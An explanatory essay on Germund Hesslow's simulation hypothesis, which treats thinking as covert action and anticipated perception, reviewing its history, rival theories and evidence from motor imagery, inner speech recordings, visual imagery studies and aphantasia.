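# The simulation hypothesis of thought: thinking as covert action and anticipated perception

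## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

The simulation hypothesis holds that thinking consists of simulated interaction with the environment. On this account, the brain prepares an action without carrying it out, produces the sights, sounds or feelings that the action would normally bring, and reacts to them much as it would to real ones. Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist and philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, proposed the hypothesis in 1994 and restated it in 2002 and 2012.

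A nurse on a ward has to get to the X-ray department of the same hospital. If she simply set off, each stretch of corridor would bring a new view, and each view would prompt the next turn. According to Hesslow, much the same thing happens if she works out the route before leaving. She begins to prepare the walk to the ward doors but takes no step. Because she has made that walk many times, preparing it brings up the view that usually follows, which is of the lifts. This view prompts her to get ready to go down two floors, as the real lifts would, and that in turn brings up the basement corridor. The process continues, without her consulting a plan of the building, until she "sees" the department's sign, or comes to a door she remembers as locked and tries another way.

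Nurses may well find their way around a hospital without a mental map of it. In *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, Hesslow (2012) cites a study of student nurses who had spent two years in a complex hospital building. They found their way around it effectively but had not formed the overall mental map that psychologists often suppose people use. He also points to evidence that someone can know a route in one direction but not in the other, which is odd if people read their routes off a map, since a map also shows the way back. These findings suggest that some mechanism simpler than a map can get people to the right place. Hesslow's simulation mechanism is a candidate, though neither finding shows that the nurses were simulating their walks.

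### The three assumptions

In 2002 Hesslow reduced the hypothesis to three assumptions about the brain:

1. Simulation of actions. The motor structures of the brain can go through much of what they do in a normal action without any movement following. The result is a covert action: one that the motor system prepares but does not execute.
2. Simulation of perception. To imagine seeing or hearing something is essentially the same process as to see or hear it, except that the activity starts within the brain and not at the eyes or ears. The result is a simulated perception.
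3. Anticipation. Through learning, an action comes to evoke the perception that usually follows it, and it does so whether the person performs the action or only prepares it.

In his lecture slides *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function* (2012), Hesslow compares covert action to a radio that is on with the volume turned down, or a car engine running with no clutch. He compares simulated perception to short-circuiting a measuring instrument so that it gives a reading with nothing to measure. He considers the evidence for these two assumptions strong, but admits that there is little direct evidence for anticipation.

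### From the outer loop to the inner one

Hesslow writes the process in four letters. S is a situation in the world, s is the activity that the situation causes in the sensory cortex, r is the preparation of a response in the frontal lobes, and R is the overt response, the movement that an onlooker could see. Capitals therefore stand for things outside the brain and small letters for things inside it. When the nurse actually walks, the sequence is:

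S1 → s1 → r1 → R1 → S2 → s2 → r2 → R2 → S3 → …

She sees the ward, gets ready to walk to the doors, and walks. Her walking puts her in front of the lifts, she sees them, and she gets ready to take one. At this stage the only road from r1 to s2 runs through the world, by way of a movement and its physical result. But the one follows the other every time she makes the trip, and Hesslow supposes that the brain learns the regularity, as it learns others, by association. Once it has done so, there is a short cut:

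r1 → s2

This is anticipation. Now let the nurse hold back R1. She stays where she is, so S2 never comes about, but s2 occurs anyway. It prompts r2, as it always did, and r2 evokes s3. What remains is a simulated chain:

s1 → r1 → s2 → r2 → s3 → r3 → …

Hesslow says that such a chain can in principle go on indefinitely, or until an external stimulus interrupts it. The scheme is economical because only half of the links in the inner chain, those from r to s, are new. The links from s to r are the ordinary ones by which a perception prompts an action, and the organism already needed them in order to behave.

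The r can stand for more than the last command before the muscles contract. Making a sandwich includes slicing the bread, which in turn includes many small movements, down to the work of single muscles. Hesslow holds that preparation at any of these levels can evoke a perception. He writes that he can imagine going to Paris in one step, and the Eiffel Tower appears. So the nurse does not have to rehearse every footstep. This makes the hypothesis much more plausible as an account of ordinary thought, but also less precise. In *Making Sense of Embodiment*, a review of several related theories, Svensson and Ziemke (2004) list the level of detail at which simulation takes place as an open question. They also ask what decides whether r leads to R or stops short. The four-letter notation can describe both cases but does not include anything that determines which one occurs.

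### What the hypothesis does without

Hesslow's motive was partly biological. People usually regard thinking as something that only humans, or at most the higher primates, can do, but no brain structure seems to specialise in it. The human prefrontal cortex is large, but its circuitry is not radically new, and the basic design of the brain is the same in people as in monkeys, rats and cows. If thinking uses the same brain processes as perceiving and acting, but without external stimuli or overt movement, it doesn't require a specialised structure. Hesslow qualified the claim in 2012, applying it to thinking "or at least some very important kinds of thinking".

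Hesslow also wants to do without mental pictures, representations and internal models. In his slides, he classes theories that use them as homunculus theories "in a new guise", meaning theories that explain how a person understands something by putting a smaller person inside who understands it. In the simulated chain, nobody runs or watches the simulation. The simulated view of the lifts prompts the next covert action just as seeing the real lifts would prompt an overt one.

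Hesslow's view differs here from some closely related theories. The philosopher Rick Grush based his emulation theory on the forward model, a mechanism from control engineering that takes a state and an action and outputs the predicted next state. Svensson and Ziemke explain that guiding a reaching hand requires something like this, because sensory feedback arrives too slowly. Grush proposed that the same circuits also serve imagery and reasoning. The link from r to s looks very much like a forward model, and Hesslow partly concedes this. He says that if an internal model is merely a pattern of connections between nerve cells that happens to give the correct output, then his associations could explain how the brain comes to have one. He avoids the term because he thinks it seems to explain more than it does, so this part of the disagreement is about wording. There is also a substantive disagreement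 about where simulation happens. Some researchers assign it to a separate system such as the cerebellum, while Hesslow insists that the areas that ordinarily produce movement and perception do the simulating themselves.

### Ancestors

Hesslow has never presented the parts of his theory as new. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which are sensations and feelings as they occur, and ideas, which are the fainter copies of them we have when we think or remember. Hesslow reads this as suggesting that perception can arise from within.

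The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain went much further in *The Senses and the Intellect*. Hesslow's slides quote the 1868 edition at length, and it contains all three assumptions. Bain noticed that the idea of an action tends to bring on the action, and concluded that the idea must be a weaker form of the action itself: "Thinking is restrained speaking or acting." He held that a remembered smell or sound occupies "the very same parts, and in the same manner" as the original. He also thought that hardly any association forms sooner than the one between our actions and their effects, such as between striking a blow and the noise and fracture that follow. By 1890, William James could describe it as the commonly received view that imagination is "only a milder degree of the same process" as perception, though this view had no real experimental support at the time.

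Bain's idea was useful to twentieth-century behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only behaviour. If thinking is behaviour too slight to see, psychology can treat it like any other behaviour. The idea lost ground when people paralysed by the drug curare were found to be still able to think. That result counts against theories that place covert behaviour in the muscles, but not against Hesslow's, which places it in the frontal lobes, upstream of the muscles. Hesslow says that his theory could fit into a behaviourist framework.

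*Human Consciousness*, a survey of theories of this kind, names the psychologist Edward Tolman and the brain researcher David Ingvar as closer predecessors. Tolman described cognition as covert trials. Ingvar, in the 1970s and after, came close to formulating consciousness as anticipatory simulation, though the survey adds that the brain images he relied on now look to be of questionable quality. Hesslow first stated the hypothesis himself in 1994, under the title *Will neuroscience explain consciousness?* In the title of his 2012 paper he called it a theory of cognition, although the paper still ended with a section on consciousness.

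### Cotterill's version

Rodney Cotterill, a biophysicist at the Danish Technical University, came to a similar view from a different starting point. *Evolution, Cognition, Consciousness, Intelligence and Creativity* (Cotterill, 2003) defines thinking as "internal simulation of our muscle-mediated interactions with our surroundings". He starts with the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims without knowing where food is and changes course when it has run into too little of it. The bacterium moves first, then gets feedback from its surroundings. Cotterill believed that human cognition follows the same order. With every step, he said, we check whether the ground is still there. In animals with the right internal loops, nerve signals can circulate without any movement, "and when that happens, the animal merely thinks".

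Cotterill knew Hesslow's 1994 paper and thought it had the order wrong. Hesslow's sequence begins with a stimulus, S, but Cotterill wanted it to begin with the animal's own drive to move. He also objected that if thought arose when animals simply learned to internalise their outward behaviour, speech could have existed before consciousness, which he found bizarre. He held instead that simulation became possible only after evolution had formed new connections between existing parts of the brain.

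The complaint about order seems less serious than the evolutionary one. The nurse's chain is a loop, so its links are the same whether one starts at s or at r, though Cotterill is right that the notation has no letter for what the nurse wants. The evolutionary complaint challenges something Hesslow counts as a strength of his theory, that it needs no new kind of circuit.

### Two other theories with the same name

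Philosophers of mind also use "simulation theory" for an account of how we understand other people. In an example from *The practical other*, I hear your stomach growl, imagine being hungry, find in myself a pretend intention to go to the cafeteria, and attribute that intention to you. One could accept this theory and reject Hesslow's account of route-finding, or the reverse. Hesslow himself distinguishes the two theories, but thinks his mechanism is probably involved when we understand others.

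The other namesake, the claim that we probably live in a computer simulation, is unrelated to his work. The argument for it, as *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) sets it out, assumes among other things that conscious minds can be simulated, that technology will keep advancing and that many advanced civilisations do not destroy themselves. The claim is about what kind of world we inhabit and would not explain how anyone thinks.

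### Three questions

Hesslow's hypothesis bears on how thinking works, why we seem to have an inner world, and what makes any state conscious at all. Much of the argument over it depends on which of these questions is at issue.

Explaining how thinking works requires a mechanism that would take the nurse from needing the X-ray department to knowing the way there. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argues that science can answer such questions by ordinary means. To explain how people report their own mental states, for instance, he says one need only specify the mechanism that retrieves the information and makes it available for speech. The three assumptions are a proposal for a mechanism of this kind. Evidence from brain scans, injuries and reaction times can support or weaken them, and researchers don't first have to settle what it feels like to plan a route.

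Hesslow uses "inner world" to mean experience that does not depend on present external input. It includes the lifts that the nurse pictures from the ward and a remark that she silently rehearses before making it. The puzzle is how there can seem to be lifts when there are none in front of her or in her head. Hesslow believes that simulation makes the appearance of an inner world unavoidable.

The remaining question concerns phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for a system to be in it. Smelling coffee is such a state, while a thermostat's registering twenty degrees presumably is not. Tononi, in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, asks why some parts of the brain generate consciousness and others, such as the cerebellum, do not, and why we are conscious when awake and much less so in dreamless sleep. *Reductive explanation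 and the ‘explanatory gap’* lays out the philosophical dispute over whether any account of physical processes and their functions could explain phenomenal consciousness, even in principle. Cotterill's theory ran into the same difficulty. Amini (2004), in *Behaviourism is Back!*, was willing to grant all of Cotterill's neuroscience but still asked why some neural firings feel like the taste of avocados and others feel like nothing.

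Explaining the inner world does not automatically explain phenomenal consciousness. When the nurse stands in front of the real lifts, she sees them consciously, but the sight comes from the lifts, so simulating them cannot be what makes the experience conscious. Conversely, Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005) trained a simulated robot that could sometimes steer for hundreds of time steps on its own sensory predictions, but whether there is anything it is like to be such a robot is a further question. The phrase "inner life" blurs the difference between having an inner world and being conscious. Hesslow quotes Chalmers as asking why physical processing should "give rise to a rich inner life at all", and offers simulation as the mechanism behind our inner world, but allows that Chalmers seems to mean more than this elsewhere.

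## Covert action: doing something without moving

An onlooker sees nothing happen while the nurse plans her walk at the ward desk, but Hesslow holds that part of the walk is under way. In an ordinary action, input from the sensory cortex and from structures concerned with motivation triggers activity at the front of the frontal lobes. This activity passes back through the premotor areas, which organise movements, to the primary motor cortex, whose cells signal to the muscles. Hesslow defines a covert action as the same flow of signals stopped before it activates the primary motor cortex, and calls it "a suppressed or unfinished action".

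The frontal lobes work as a hierarchy. A cell in the primary motor cortex controls a single muscle or a small group of muscles, enough to bend a finger or raise a hand. Grasping and lifting a cup requires many such cells to fire in the right order, and the command for the whole sequence comes from further forward, with help from the cerebellum and the basal ganglia. Commands for larger actions come from even further forward. The nurse's decision to go to X-ray therefore comes from near the front of the frontal lobes, while the command to bend her knee comes from near the back.

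This is why Hesslow counts "going to Paris" as a covert action. A real trip also begins with a command that specifies no leg movements, and the details come later, as the traveller packs and finds the station. So an imagined action can also start out general, and it may never become more specific. Similarly, someone can imagine drawing a triangle without imagining each pencil stroke. Covert actions range from a finger movement that stops at the last moment to a journey that never gets beyond its most general command. But nearly all the experiments concern the lower end of this range: hand movements, short walks and single syllables.

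### Thinking while paralysed

The behaviourists had put covert action in the muscles. John B. Watson, who founded the movement, titled a 1920 paper *Is thinking merely the action of language mechanisms?*, and he is associated with the view that thought is speech too slight to hear. *Inner speech and the body error theory* (Endicott, 2024) describes several experiments that detected muscle activity during thought. The psychologist Alexander Sokolov put a vibration sensor on students' tongues and recorded tiny movements while they did sums, read silently or listened to a text. Frank McGuigan and Andrew Dollins found that people's lips were active when they read the letter P, which is pronounced with the lips, but not when they read T. Their tongues were active for T but not for P.

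The best-known evidence against the muscular theory came from anaesthetics. In 1947 Scott Smith and his colleagues tested whether curare, which stops nerves from driving the muscles, also affects the brain. Smith was the subject. His colleagues paralysed him completely and kept him breathing artificially, and he later reported that he had been awake and thinking throughout. If thinking consisted of muscle movement, it should have stopped when he was paralysed.

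Endicott doubts that the experiment was decisive, because minute muscle activity may survive curare and nobody measured Smith's speech muscles. His own theory depends on such activity. He thinks the inner voice is an illusion that arises when the brain combines slight activity in the speech muscles with quiet sounds such as breathing.

Hesslow doesn't need to take a side in this dispute, because curare acts where the nerve meets the muscle, and a covert action stops well before that point. But the experiment doesn't support his view, since people who believe that thought has nothing to do with movement would also have expected Smith to keep thinking.

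Lasting paralysis is a harder case. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, a 2024 review, suggests that people in the late stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may develop difficulty producing ideas because nothing they intend has any effect. Hesslow has reason to take this possibility seriously, because he says that people learn what their actions lead to, and what they have learned might fade if they can no longer act. His theory does not specify whether or how quickly this would happen.

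### Imagined movements

In 1989 Jean Decety and colleagues asked people to walk blindfolded to familiar places, starting a stopwatch when they set off and stopping it when they thought they had arrived. Later the same people imagined the walks. For each person, the imagined walk took about as long as the real one. One would expect this if imagining a walk uses the machinery of walking, but also if people simply know how long a walk takes and wait for about that long. Hesslow regards such results as suggestive at best. In *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?*, O’Shea and Moran (2017) cite studies in which real and imagined times differed when the task was complex, needed both hands or involved carrying a load.

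Brain imaging gives better evidence. In 1977 David Ingvar and Lars Philipsson measured blood flow in the brain, which rises where nerve cells are more active, while some people moved a hand and others only imagined doing so. Both groups showed more activity towards the front of the frontal lobes, but only those who moved showed it in the primary motor cortex, which matches Hesslow's definition. Ingvar's images may have been of doubtful quality, but many later studies with better scanners also found that imagined movement activates the premotor areas.

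Magnetic stimulation complicates this picture. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex can make a muscle twitch, and the weaker the pulse needed, the closer the cells there are to firing. In 1999 Luciano Fadiga and colleagues found that when people imagined a movement, a weaker pulse was enough to excite the cells that would have produced it. Hesslow concludes that imagining a movement activates, though weakly, "even the final motor output from the cortex". If so, the signals do not always stop before the primary motor cortex, although his definition requires them to. It would be more accurate to say that they can get that far but are too weak to move anything, a small change that still leaves the muscles out of the theory.

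Hesslow's most striking case is a patient with damage to both parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, whom John Schwoebel and colleagues described in 2002. When asked only to imagine moving a hand, the patient moved it without noticing. Hesslow infers that an imagined movement is the real movement with its execution suppressed, and that this patient had lost the ability to suppress it. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a single person with an unusual injury. O'Shea and Moran cite other studies in which parietal damage made people worse at imagining movements, so this patient may not have been imagining in the normal way.

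These cases bear on Svensson and Ziemke's question of what decides whether a prepared action goes ahead. The brain might block a full-strength command, or it might keep the command weak from the start. According to O'Shea and Moran, the research tentatively favours a weak command, with the restraint built into the act of imagining. They also describe an experiment in which people found it harder to respond with a hand or foot while imagining using it. This could mean the brain had blocked movement in that limb, or just that imagining had taken up the attention needed to move it.

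### The inner voice

Speech allows a closer comparison between covert and overt action, because each word involves its own movements. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS or a stroke. The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. The researchers wanted to know whether the motor cortex produces inner speech with a separate pattern of activity that doesn't affect the muscles, or with the same pattern as real speech but too weak to move them.

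In the recordings, a word produced a similar but weaker pattern when the participant imagined saying it than when they tried to say it, and the patterns for different words were less distinct. A computer program trained only on attempted speech could also identify inner speech at better than chance. Programs trained on both kinds of speech transcribed whole sentences that three participants imagined saying, drawn from a 50-word vocabulary, with between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. This is probably the closest anyone has come to observing what Hesslow calls r, a prepared response, without R, the overt response that normally follows.

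Inner speech differs from attempted speech in more than strength. When Kunz and colleagues mixed attempted and imagined words in the same session, they found another difference in activity, which they call the motor-intent dimension, that separated trying to speak from imagining it, whatever the word was. In all four participants, it was at least about as large as the differences between words. Hesslow's notation cannot show whether r will lead to R, and this dimension may be what it is missing. The finding suggests where to look for how the brain settles on an intention, but does not explain how it does so.

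One of the four participants had ALS, depended on a ventilator and could communicate only by moving the eyes. This person's attempted and imagined speech looked identical from outside but could be distinguished in the recordings. Smith showed that thinking survives temporary paralysis. This case is more useful for Hesslow's purposes because it shows that preparing to speak also survives paralysis, even when the paralysis is lasting.

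Covert speech also occurs without instruction. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows, then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could read the sequence from a speech area of the motor cortex, presumably because the participant was silently repeating words like "up, right, up". They could not read it when the same kind of sequence appeared as a line drawing, which is easier to remember as a picture. In another task, two participants counted shapes of a certain colour on a screen, and the numbers that the program detected tended to rise as they counted.

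Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, tested whether inner speech produces an efference copy. This is a copy of an outgoing motor command, which the brain is thought to keep when we act and use to predict what we are about to sense. One sign of this is that the brain responds less strongly to the sound of our own voice than to the same sound from elsewhere. Whitford's team asked 42 people to say "ba" or "bi" in their heads just as a line crossed a mark on a screen, and at the same moment played them a voice saying one of the two syllables. The early electrical response to the sound, about a tenth of a second after it began, was smaller when the inner syllable matched the one they heard. When the two differed, the response was no smaller than when people just listened.

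Participants could not know which syllable was coming, so a difference in attention beforehand cannot explain the effect of a match. The experiment also timed the inner syllable more precisely than earlier work. In one earlier study, Tian and Poeppel let people produce the inner syllable at any time within 2.4 seconds. In another, they had people press a button as they produced it, but pressing a button can itself weaken the response to a sound. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* argued in 2014 that the earlier recordings did not support the usual view of how the brain monitors inner speech, but the 2017 experiment is considerably harder to dismiss.

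The participants were told to imagine moving their mouths and producing the sound, so they may also have imagined hearing it. The smaller response could therefore come from the imagined sound alone, with no motor command involved. A follow-up in which 30 people spoke aloud found the same difference between matching and mismatching syllables, but this time the response was smallest when people only listened. That makes the comparison with passive listening less reliable than the comparison between the two syllables. Whitford, Godwin and colleagues were still studying the mechanism in 2026, in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*.

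Covert speech also seems to vary in intensity. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people as they silently repeated syllables either softly or loudly, and found more activity in speech motor areas when the inner voice was louder. We would expect this if the strength of the covert action affects how vivid its imagined result is. But the sample was small, and "speaking" loudly in one's head may just take more effort.

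### Does the motor activity do any of the thinking?

Even if all this evidence is sound, Hesslow could still be wrong, because motor activity might accompany thought without helping to produce it. In *Embodied Cognition and Mirror Neurons*, Caramazza, Anzellotti and colleagues (2014) raise this objection to theories that explain our grasp of meaning by the re-enactment of perception and movement. They argue that two tasks can activate the same brain area while using different cells within it. Even if the cells are the same, the motor activity might be a result of the thought rather than a cause.

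Reading words such as "kick" and "pick" can activate motor areas, which some researchers took as evidence that understanding the words involves covertly kicking or picking. But motor cortex responds differently to action verbs than to other verbs, and this difference disappeared when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a temporal lobe area that processes verb meaning. That area is outside the motor system, so the motor activity seemed to depend on understanding the words, not the other way round.

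The recordings by Kunz and colleagues largely answer the point about different cells. The same electrodes picked up related patterns for attempted and imagined words, and a program trained on one could decode the other. However, the recordings give Hesslow's critics some support on the direction of cause and effect, because the motor cortex also responded when participants only listened. In one participant, the researchers could identify heard words 92% of the time, compared with 80% for words the participant tried to say aloud. Listeners may silently repeat what they hear, but without separate evidence of this, activity in a speech area is not enough to show that someone is covertly speaking.

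The objection of Caramazza and colleagues has less force against Hesslow than against its original targets. He can accept that the nurse understands the word "lift" without covertly stepping into one, but his hypothesis requires that preparing to walk helps produce the next view she imagines. The direct test would be to disrupt her premotor areas while she plans the route and see whether she gets lost. O'Shea and Moran cite studies in which magnetic disruption of the parietal lobe made people worse at imagining movements, but Hesslow places covert action in the frontal lobes. So there is good evidence that covert action occurs during thought, but much less evidence that thought depends on it.

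O'Shea and Moran's main target is neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's motor simulation theory, which holds that imagined actions use the same mechanisms as real ones but are not carried out. They agree that imagined and real actions share many brain regions but deny that the networks are identical. For example, imagining a movement tends to involve more activity in the prefrontal cortex than performing it, and activates a different part of the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements. They also object that nobody has properly described the mechanism called "simulation". *Imagining the way forward*, a 2022 review of theories of motor imagery, raises the same objection.

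Hesslow can meet some of this criticism. He can explain what starts a simulation, which is whatever would have prompted the real action, and what keeps it going, since each simulated perception prompts the next covert action. He has more trouble explaining what ends it. He says that an external stimulus can break off the chain, but the nurse stops planning when she imagines reaching X-ray, even if nothing around her has changed. O'Shea and Moran note that a theory based on learned associations still has this problem. It is related to Cotterill's complaint about the order of events, because a chain with no record of the nurse's goal also has nothing to mark when she has reached it.

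*Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that imagining a movement overlaps more in the brain with holding something in mind for a short time than with carrying out a movement. This seems to count against Hesslow, since one might expect the opposite if an imagined movement were just a movement with the last stage missing. But he thinks that working memory is itself a kind of covert action, which would explain the overlap. When a monkey sees someone hide food under one of two cards and has to wait a few seconds before choosing, on his account it keeps itself ready to lift the right card, and as long as it does so, it goes on "seeing" the food beneath. However, overlap with movement would also have supported his view, so it is unclear what result would count against it.

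### Can any mental step be an action?

The same difficulty affects the abstract actions. If going to Paris in one step is a covert action, then perhaps so are doubting a friend's story, comparing two prices and noticing that an argument doesn't follow. One could describe each as an abstract action whose execution the brain withholds. Then the claim that thinking consists partly of covert action would mean only that thinking is something we do.

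Hesslow's definition can exclude some cases. A covert action is an unfinished version of an overt one, so there must be some way to finish it. Thinking of going to Paris passes this test because the same general command, if the brain did not suppress it, would lead to packing a bag and catching a train. Noticing that an argument doesn't follow seems to fail, because it isn't the early part of any movement. A person might say "that doesn't follow" aloud, but can usually notice the mistake before finding the words.

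Hesslow can use inner speech to argue that many of the doubtful cases are covert action. A person working through an argument in words is covertly speaking, and speaking is an action. Hesslow describes inner conversation as a chain in which one hears one's own unspoken remark and replies to it. But this covers only thought in words. Endicott points out that a significant number of people report no inner speech, and that some thoughts seem to come without words or images. Hesslow could reply that these people are performing covert actions of some other kind, but he would then have to say which ones.

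The line-drawing task shows what this would involve. The participant remembered a sequence of movements, but the speech area showed no sign of silent naming. A supporter of Hesslow might say that the participant was covertly drawing the lines, or covertly moving the eyes along them. Either could be right, and researchers could test it by recording from the areas that control the hands or the eyes, first during the real movement and then during the memory task. Without such a test, the suggestion only explains away a result that the theory did not predict.

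Nobody has yet made the equivalent comparison for general commands like going to Paris. Researchers would have to identify the brain activity that starts a real journey and find the same activity in someone who only imagines the journey. This is much harder than comparing a spoken syllable with a silent one, because the front of the frontal lobes takes part in many kinds of thought, and activity there does not by itself show that someone has begun an action. Hesslow's claim about abstract actions is specific enough to test, but the evidence from hands and syllables does not establish it.

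## Simulated perception: seeing and hearing without a stimulus

When the nurse at the ward desk gets ready to walk to the doors, she "sees" the lifts, although they are not in front of her. This is a simulated perception, and it can occur in any of the senses.

Here Hesslow assumes only that something within the brain can produce activity in the sensory cortex, and that this activity resembles real perception closely enough to have some of the same effects. He makes no claim about what a mental image is, and in particular does not claim that it is a picture.

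### Pictures in the head

Other researchers did claim this, partly because of an experiment on mental rotation. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of three-dimensional objects and asked whether the two were identical or mirror images. The larger the angle between the objects, the longer people took to answer, as if they had to turn one of them in their minds. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images have some of the properties of pictures.

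The best-known critic of this view, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, thought that such experiments could be explained in other ways. For instance, people know that a large turn takes longer than a small one, and this knowledge might affect their timing even if they have nothing like a picture to turn. The same doubt arose about the imagined walks that Decety timed. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026) note in *The diversity of consciousness* that people can also solve rotation tasks by putting the shapes into words or by comparing single features. The philosopher Ian Phillips adds in *Aphantasia reimagined* (2025) that people find it as easy to rotate an object in depth as flat on the page. That would be odd if they were turning a detailed picture, and suggests that they use something more like a sketch of the object's layout.

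Hesslow, who wants to do without inner pictures, can stay out of most of this dispute. If the nurse can see the real lifts without a picture of them in her head, she can imagine them without one too. But if people solved rotation tasks by knowledge alone, with no activity in their sensory cortex, his second assumption would be false. Hesslow grants that the rotation experiments are hard to evaluate, and he puts more weight on measurements of the brain.

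### What happens in the sensory cortex

In one of the earliest of these experiments, from 1977, Richard Davidson and Gary Schwartz measured electrical activity over the cortex while people imagined flashes of light or someone touching their arm. Imagined flashes increased activity in the visual cortex, and imagined touches increased it in the area that receives signals from the arm. In 1993, teams led by Kosslyn and by Denis Le Bihan each found with brain scanners that the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, became active when people visualised something. Other researchers found that the auditory cortex became active when people imagined sounds.

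Further along the visual pathway, some areas respond mainly to one kind of thing. One area responds strongly to faces, and in 2000 Kathleen O'Craven and Nancy Kanwisher found that it also became active when people only imagined faces. Imagining places activated an area that responds to places. Damage that includes the face area can impair both recognising and imagining faces, which suggests that imagining a face depends on this part of the brain.

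Scans of this kind do not show whether perception and imagery use the same cells. Caramazza and colleagues raised the same objection about the motor system. Cross-decoding, which Kunz and colleagues used to compare attempted and inner speech, can bring researchers closer to an answer. For imagery, researchers train a program on brain activity from seeing and test it on activity from imagining. *Multivariate cross-classification* describes an early success, in which a program trained on brain activity from people looking at the letters X and O could tell which letter they were imagining.

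In 2026, Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded from single neurons in a brain area that helps us recognise what we see. Their participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to monitor their seizures. The patients looked at objects, then imagined some of them. Caltech's *Imagine That* reports that about 40% of the neurons became active again during imagining and responded much as they had during vision. The responses were clear enough for the team to reconstruct the imagined objects. This is very direct evidence for simulated perception, but the resemblance to vision is limited, since more than half of the neurons did not reactivate.

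It is less clear how far back in the visual pathway a simulated perception has to reach. Many people with damage to the visual cortex lose the ability to form images, which Hesslow takes as support for his hypothesis. But Monzel and colleagues cite patients with damage to the primary visual cortex who could still visualise normally. Some researchers conclude that imagery doesn't need this area. Hesslow's assumption can accommodate such patients because he refers only to "sensory cortex", which includes the areas for faces and objects.

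### Imagined squares and imagined mistakes

Damage to the parietal lobe can cause neglect, a condition in which people are unable to notice anything on one side of what they see. In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked patients with neglect to imagine standing on one side of a familiar square and describe it from memory. The patients described only the buildings on their right. When they imagined standing on the opposite side, they described the buildings they had just left out, which were now on their right. So they had not forgotten those buildings, and what they could report depended on where they imagined standing, as it would have in the real square. The finding shows that remembering a scene and seeing one share a limit. But the damage was in an area that handles space and attention, so the finding provides little evidence about the visual cortex itself.

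Hesslow's hypothesis requires simulated perceptions to have effects, because each one prompts the next covert action in his chain. A series of experiments by Ronald Finke in 1979 supports this. When people wear prisms that shift everything they see to one side, they miss when they point at a target. With practice, their nervous system adjusts and they stop missing. Finke found that people also adjusted when they only imagined making the pointing errors, so an imagined sight had an effect that normally requires a real one.

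Simulated perceptions can affect the body too. Hesslow cites a study in which people who imagined exercising their legs had faster heartbeats and breathing, in proportion to the effort they imagined. People's pupils also shrink when they imagine a bright light, as they do when they see one. Since nobody can directly control the size of their pupils, this is hard to explain as people acting out what they think the experimenter expects.

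### People who picture nothing

The nurse might say that she can't picture the lifts, or anything else. People with aphantasia report little or no voluntary visual imagery. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire that asks people to imagine scenes such as a sunrise and rate 16 details from "no image at all" to "as vivid as normal vision", for a total score between 16 and 80. Monzel and colleagues estimate that around 3–5% of people have aphantasia. Most of them have faint images, and under 1% of people have none.

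People with aphantasia mostly don't struggle with tasks that seem to require imagery. Phillips describes a 2022 study in which Zoë Pounder and colleagues gave them a mental rotation task. They were about as accurate as other people and, like them, took longer over larger angles. They also had to work out in their heads how many moves it would take to rearrange some coloured balls. Hesslow uses a very similar puzzle as an example of simulation, in which the player imagines moving a ball, "sees" the new arrangement and reacts to it with another imagined move. The participants with aphantasia solved the puzzle just as accurately as the others, though they were somewhat slower on harder problems.

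People with aphantasia may do visual memory tasks without simulating anything. In a study by Rebecca Keogh and colleagues, participants had to remember the angle of a striped patch. Most people remember vertical and horizontal stripes better than slanted ones, but those with aphantasia showed no such difference, which suggests that they were remembering a verbal label such as "two o'clock". That would limit Hesslow's theory without refuting it, since he applies it only to some important kinds of thinking. But labels can't easily explain the results of another study, which showed the stripes for only a quarter of a second and then covered them with another pattern, to leave no time for putting the angle into words. People with aphantasia still did as well as everyone else.

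Weber, Christophel and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, scanned the brains of 20 people with strong imagery and 20 with weak imagery. Each participant saw two striped patches in turn, learned which one to remember, and held its angle in mind for ten seconds in front of an otherwise empty screen. The researchers could reconstruct the angle from activity in the early visual areas equally well in both groups, and the quality of the reconstruction was related to how precisely people remembered the angle. The visual cortex therefore seems to hold information that people with weak imagery do not experience as an image. However, the weak group's average imagery score was about 41 out of 80, so many of its members had some imagery, and everyone had seen the stripes only moments before.

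### Imagery without images?

Michel, Morales and colleagues argue in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight* that people with aphantasia produce mental images unconsciously. They compare these people to patients with blindsight, who say they cannot see an object but can often guess correctly what or where it is. On this view, people with aphantasia can use the information in their mental images for reasoning without experiencing the images.

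This makes it hard to explain why some of the usual effects of imagery are missing. If someone imagines green stripes and then sees green stripes with one eye and red stripes with the other, they are more likely to perceive the green ones. Phillips cites experiments in which people with aphantasia did not show this effect. Their pupils also did not respond to imagined light, and frightening stories did not make them sweat, although frightening pictures did. Michel and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have tried to imagine anything, since the instruction could have seemed pointless to them. Phillips finds this implausible because people form images spontaneously when they read a story, and the participants had read the stories closely enough to summarise them afterwards. In the pupil experiment, the participants' pupils also widened when they had more objects to imagine, which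 suggests that they were trying.

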